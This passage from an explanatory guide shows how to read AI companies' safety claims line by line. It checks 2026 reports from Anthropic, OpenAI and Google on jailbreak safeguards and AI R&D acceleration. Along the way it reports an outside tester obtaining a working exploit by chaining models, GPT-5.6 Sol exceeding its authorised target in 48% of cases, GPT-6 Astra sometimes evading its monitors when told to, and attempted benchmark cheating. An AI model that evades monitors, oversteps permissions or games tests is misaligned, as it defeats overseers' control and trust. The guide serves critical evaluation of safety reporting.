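The score should also record who found each mistake and how long the company took to correct it. Anthropic narrowed its claim about red-teaming within three days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update after three days. Quick corrections are a reason to trust a company's later statements more, but the original claim still counts as a mistake.

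This method doesn't work for claims about the overall risk of catastrophe. If one company's models carried a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and another's carried a 0.01% risk, their chances of getting through ten years without one would be about 90% and 99.9%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which company had been right to call its risk "very low". It is more useful to check the claims that support the rating, such as how much of a model's work the company monitors and how often its staff catch misbehaviour that testers have planted.

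## Three recent claims read line by line

Few readers have time to score a company's record over a year. More often, they want to know how much to believe one sentence from a new document.

Any 200-page document contains a sentence that looks bad on its own, so choosing one fairly takes a rule. The rule here is to read from the first page and take the first full sentence in which the company says that a risk is low or a safeguard works. A sentence saying only that the company strengthened a safeguard doesn't qualify, because it describes the company's work and not the result. One sentence per document is too few to judge the whole document.

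Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published the three documents in September and October 2026, and all three companies have released newer models since. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's next model a day later, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The analysis below covers the older models and doesn't carry over to the new ones. For example, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI gives GPT-6.2 Astra a higher danger rating for AI self-improvement than GPT-6.2 Sol, which it launched the same day.

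The same seven questions apply to each sentence:

1. What did the company count?
2. What did it compare the result with?
3. How hard did the testers try?
4. Which system did they test?
5. What do the qualifying words take away?
6. What do the detailed results add or contradict?
7. Who outside the company checked?

### Anthropic: safeguards that "prevent"

In the summary of its September card, Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 has "additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks" in risky fields, such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same work can serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

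The sentence contains no number, and "certain tasks" could mean a few tasks or thousands. The evidence for cybersecurity comes much later in the card, where Anthropic describes the tests by Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs. Those firms looked for universal jailbreaks and working exploits, so the relevant figures are how many of each they found. Their results don't support the biology half of the claim, which needs separate evidence.

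"Additional" implies a comparison with Mythos 5.1, the same model with some of the safeguards relaxed. Fable 5.1 is certainly the more restricted of the two, but judging whether it is restricted enough for general use requires knowing how hard people tried to get past the restrictions. Anthropic gives the number of requests for both firms and the hours for one.

The most important word in the sentence is "it", which limits Anthropic's claim to what Fable 5.1 will do. An attacker can use several models, as Trajectory Labs' testers did in the four sessions that produced a working exploit. The safeguards may have stopped Fable 5.1 from doing the whole job in those sessions, but they didn't prevent the exploit.

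The word "certain" makes the claim weaker than it sounds. But the summary uses "prevent" without qualification, which is firmer than Anthropic's statement elsewhere in the card that jailbreaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

On the published evidence about cybersecurity, Anthropic could have written:

> One outside firm tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards for about 74 hours, with more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it did get a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying crucial steps. A second firm ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.

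This version drops the mention of biology and the word "prevent", but adds how long the safeguards held, against whom, and how the testers got round them.

In November, Anthropic changed the wording and called the safeguards on Fable 5.2 "strong". It is hard to think of a finding that would contradict that word, whereas a single exploit could contradict "prevent". The model behind the safeguards is also more capable, so filters that were good enough for an earlier model may not be good enough for this one. Mowshowitz quotes a result from the November card in which 13 of 16 people in an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

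### OpenAI: "significantly more robust"

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra is a list of seven points. The first is a warning that Astra has reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI adds that it "significantly strengthened" its protections, but that describes an action OpenAI took. Under the rule, the reader stops at the heading of the second point, "GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than its predecessors."

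OpenAI narrows the claim in the next sentence, where it says Astra is more robust to jailbreaks than a single predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim also covers "longer trajectories", meaning tasks or conversations with many steps, which is useful because some attacks work only gradually.

OpenAI names its baseline, but the overview gives no success rate for either model, so a reader can't tell how large the improvement is.

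OpenAI describes its effort as "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", but doesn't give the hours, attempts or number of testers. In regression testing, it replays jailbreaks that testers found in earlier periods to check that they no longer work. It also ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest internal attackers.

The new attacks are much better evidence than the replayed ones. Suppose a company collects 200 jailbreaks that work on its old model and trains the new model to resist 190 of them. The success rate on that collection falls from 100% to 5%, but a new technique might work as well against the new model as against the old one. OpenAI doesn't say in the overview how much of the improvement comes from each kind of test.

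The name "GPT-6 Astra" also covers at least two settings, because OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The overview doesn't specify which setting the testers faced. This could matter a good deal, because a tester who sends jailbreaks all day may well get flagged and meet the stricter setting, while an attacker with a new account would start with the looser one.

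"Significantly" appears six times in the overview and "significant" four times. Statisticians call a difference significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Such a difference can be tiny. With 100,000 independent trials of each model, a fall from 5.0% to 4.8% would qualify. Most people use the word to mean "a lot", and nothing in the overview shows which meaning OpenAI intended.

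OpenAI was more exact about other results. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports a larger difference in a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

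Those rates are much more informative than "significantly", but OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases alongside them. It also says that Sol ran "without production safeguards" but doesn't say in the same sentence whether Astra did too. If Astra had its safeguards on, some of the fall from 48% to zero may be due to them rather than to the model.

Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The change log now includes a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is about the alignment tests, but it applies equally to jailbreaks. OpenAI also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to training. Anyone who read only the launch-day announcement would have missed both changes.

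Readers can look for the size of the improvement against jailbreaks on pages 13 and 14 of the card, where OpenAI has separate sections on static and multi-turn attacks. The contents list names two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, both under alignment and the institute also under monitorability. Neither is listed under jailbreaks, so their involvement is no reason to be more confident in this claim.

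From the overview alone, the strongest accurate version is:

> In our own and outside testing, GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including attacks spread over many steps.

The revised sentence omits "significantly" and the other predecessors. Little else changes, because the overview contains no jailbreak figures that would make the sentence more precise.

In the fifth point on the same list, OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this unwelcome result on launch day, where hurried readers would see it.

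### Google: "no significant end-to-end acceleration"

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) puts its contents list before its summary and states some of its findings as headings. Under the rule, the claim to read is therefore one of these headings: "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." It comes from an assessment of the risks from AI that helps to develop more AI.

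Anyone skimming the table of contents sees this heading without its evidence, which belongs in the section that starts on page 74. Judging the heading alone is fair, since many people will read no further, but it is a harder test than the one for Anthropic's sentence, which had a whole card to support it.

A claim about acceleration compares two speeds, and the heading gives neither. The baseline could be research without any AI, research a year ago, or research with the previous Gemini model. Suppose AI made a company's research 30% faster last year and makes it 40% faster now. The newest model has added less than 8%, because 1.4 divided by 1.3 is about 1.08. The company could then say that its new model causes no significant acceleration, although AI as a whole has made its research 40% faster.

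It's also unclear whether the heading refers to Google's own research or the whole field's, and whether the speed-up comes from Argon or from all the AI tools the researchers use.

"End-to-end" removes more from the claim than any other word. If AI speeds up only part of a process, the rest limits the overall gain. Let *s* be the share of the original time that goes into the part AI speeds up, and let *k* be how many times faster that part becomes. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of:

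1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*]

| Share of research time that AI speeds up | That part becomes | Whole process becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times as fast | 1.10 times as fast |
| 30% | 10 times as fast | 1.37 times as fast |
| 50% | 10 times as fast | 1.82 times as fast |
| 50% | Instant | 2 times as fast |

AI could therefore take over nearly a third of the work and leave the whole process only 37% faster. Whether 37% is "significant" depends on the threshold, which the heading doesn't give. Anthropic's threshold involves a sustained doubling of progress, and METR's best estimate for the speed-up inside Anthropic was about 1.9 times, so a company using that threshold could call even a 90% gain insignificant.

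The qualifiers "significant" and "end-to-end" matter. Without them, the claim would be that AI isn't accelerating research at all, which would be hard to defend beside the next heading in Google's report, "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved". Google deserves some credit for putting the two headings together.

Google includes a section called "Independent External Safety Testing" in its chapters on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Its assessment of AI research has a threat model and two findings, but no such section. A general section on outside testing starts on page 19, and readers should check it before concluding that nobody else examined the claim.

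Taken together, the two headings support this version:

> AI now automates some parts of AI research, but people remain involved, and we have found no significant speed-up of the process as a whole.

The revised claim uses "we have found no" instead of "there is no" because Google can report only what its assessment detected. It also mentions the partial automation in the same sentence, so that the reassuring part isn't quoted without it.

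### The three side by side

The answers for Anthropic come from its card, those for OpenAI mainly from its overview, and those for Google from the headings in the contents list. The table shows what a reader can learn at each level of detail and doesn't rank the companies.

| Question | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company count? | Universal jailbreaks and working exploits, for cybersecurity | No rate in the overview | No measure in the heading |
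| Compared with what? | Mythos 5.1, implied by "additional" | "GPT-5.6 Sol" | No baseline in the heading |
| With how much effort? | 74 hours and over 6,500 requests by one firm, over 6,700 prompts by another | "Rigorous", with no amount | Nothing in the heading |
| On which system? | Fable 5.1 alone, without help from other models | "GPT-6 Astra", refusal setting not given | Neither the model nor whose research |
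| What do the qualifying words remove? | "Certain" leaves the tasks open | "Significantly" gives no size | "End-to-end" excludes partial speed-ups |
| What do the details add or contradict? | "Not impossible", and exploits in four sessions with a weaker model's help | Later warning that no observed failures doesn't prove reliability | "Some components" are becoming automated |
| Who else checked? | Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs | "External" testers, unnamed | No outside testing listed in that assessment |

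Each company does something the others could copy. OpenAI states its baseline next to the claim. Anthropic names its outside testers and says how much work they did. Google follows a reassuring finding with one that limits it.

Some of the gaps have understandable reasons. OpenAI would help attackers if it described the jailbreaks that still work on Astra. But a success rate doesn't reveal how an attack works, so security isn't a good reason to leave the rate out of the overview. Google has a commercial reason to keep the pace of its research from rivals, but it could publish a wide range, or show the figure to an outside reviewer, as Anthropic did with the redacted parts of its 2025 pilot risk report.

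Secrecy doesn't explain why Anthropic wrote only "certain tasks", because the company had already published a list of what the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 should block. It could have pointed readers to an updated list.

One more sentence would have repaired each claim. Anthropic already had the figures for its sentence, while those for OpenAI and Google are invented:

- **Anthropic:** "In 74 hours, outside testers got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one with a weaker model's help."
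- **OpenAI:** "In 2,000 multi-step attacks by our newest automated attacker, 3% succeeded against Astra and 9% against GPT-5.6 Sol, both without extra safeguards."
- **Google:** "We estimate that AI makes our research 10% to 40% faster than it would be without AI, and we would call a doubling significant."

### If you have five minutes

The three full reports total more than 360 pages, which would take over twelve hours to read at two minutes a page. A reader who searches the document for key words can probably answer the seven questions about a single claim in an hour. Most of that time is spent finding the detailed results and working out which system each one describes.

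For a reader with only five minutes, the most useful questions are what the company counted, what it compared the result with, and which system it tested. Asking what OpenAI counted reveals that its overview has no jailbreak rate. Asking about the comparison reveals that Google's heading has no baseline, and asking which system was tested leads to the exploits that Trajectory Labs got with a second model.

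1. **First two minutes:** Look for a number in the claim and for the total it comes from. If there is no number, search the document for "attempts", "success rate" or the name of the test.
2. **Third minute:** Find the baseline, and check that the company gives its actual result as well as the improvement.
3. **Fourth minute:** Search for "without safeguards", "snapshot" and "helpful-only" to see whether the tested system is the one you would use.
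4. **Last minute:** Read the change log, if there is one. Companies often put corrections there and leave the announcement as it was.

In *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*, O'Shei (2026) relays two of Google's claims about the model in one sentence: successful cheating attempts on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark fell to zero, and unsupported claims fell by half compared with Argon.

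The word "successful" matters because a model that tries to cheat and fails also scores zero. The testers could therefore have got this result by closing the loopholes in the benchmark, without any change in the model's behaviour. O'Shei's summary doesn't include the number of tasks. The baseline for "by half" is Argon, but no starting rate is given.

Answering the question about the system requires checking the dates. O'Shei wrote on 29 October, when only selected partners could use Carbon. Google opened it to developers, businesses and the public on 10 November, so a new customer should check whether the results describe the version and safeguards they will get. Until they have checked, the zero is an encouraging result, but only on one benchmark.
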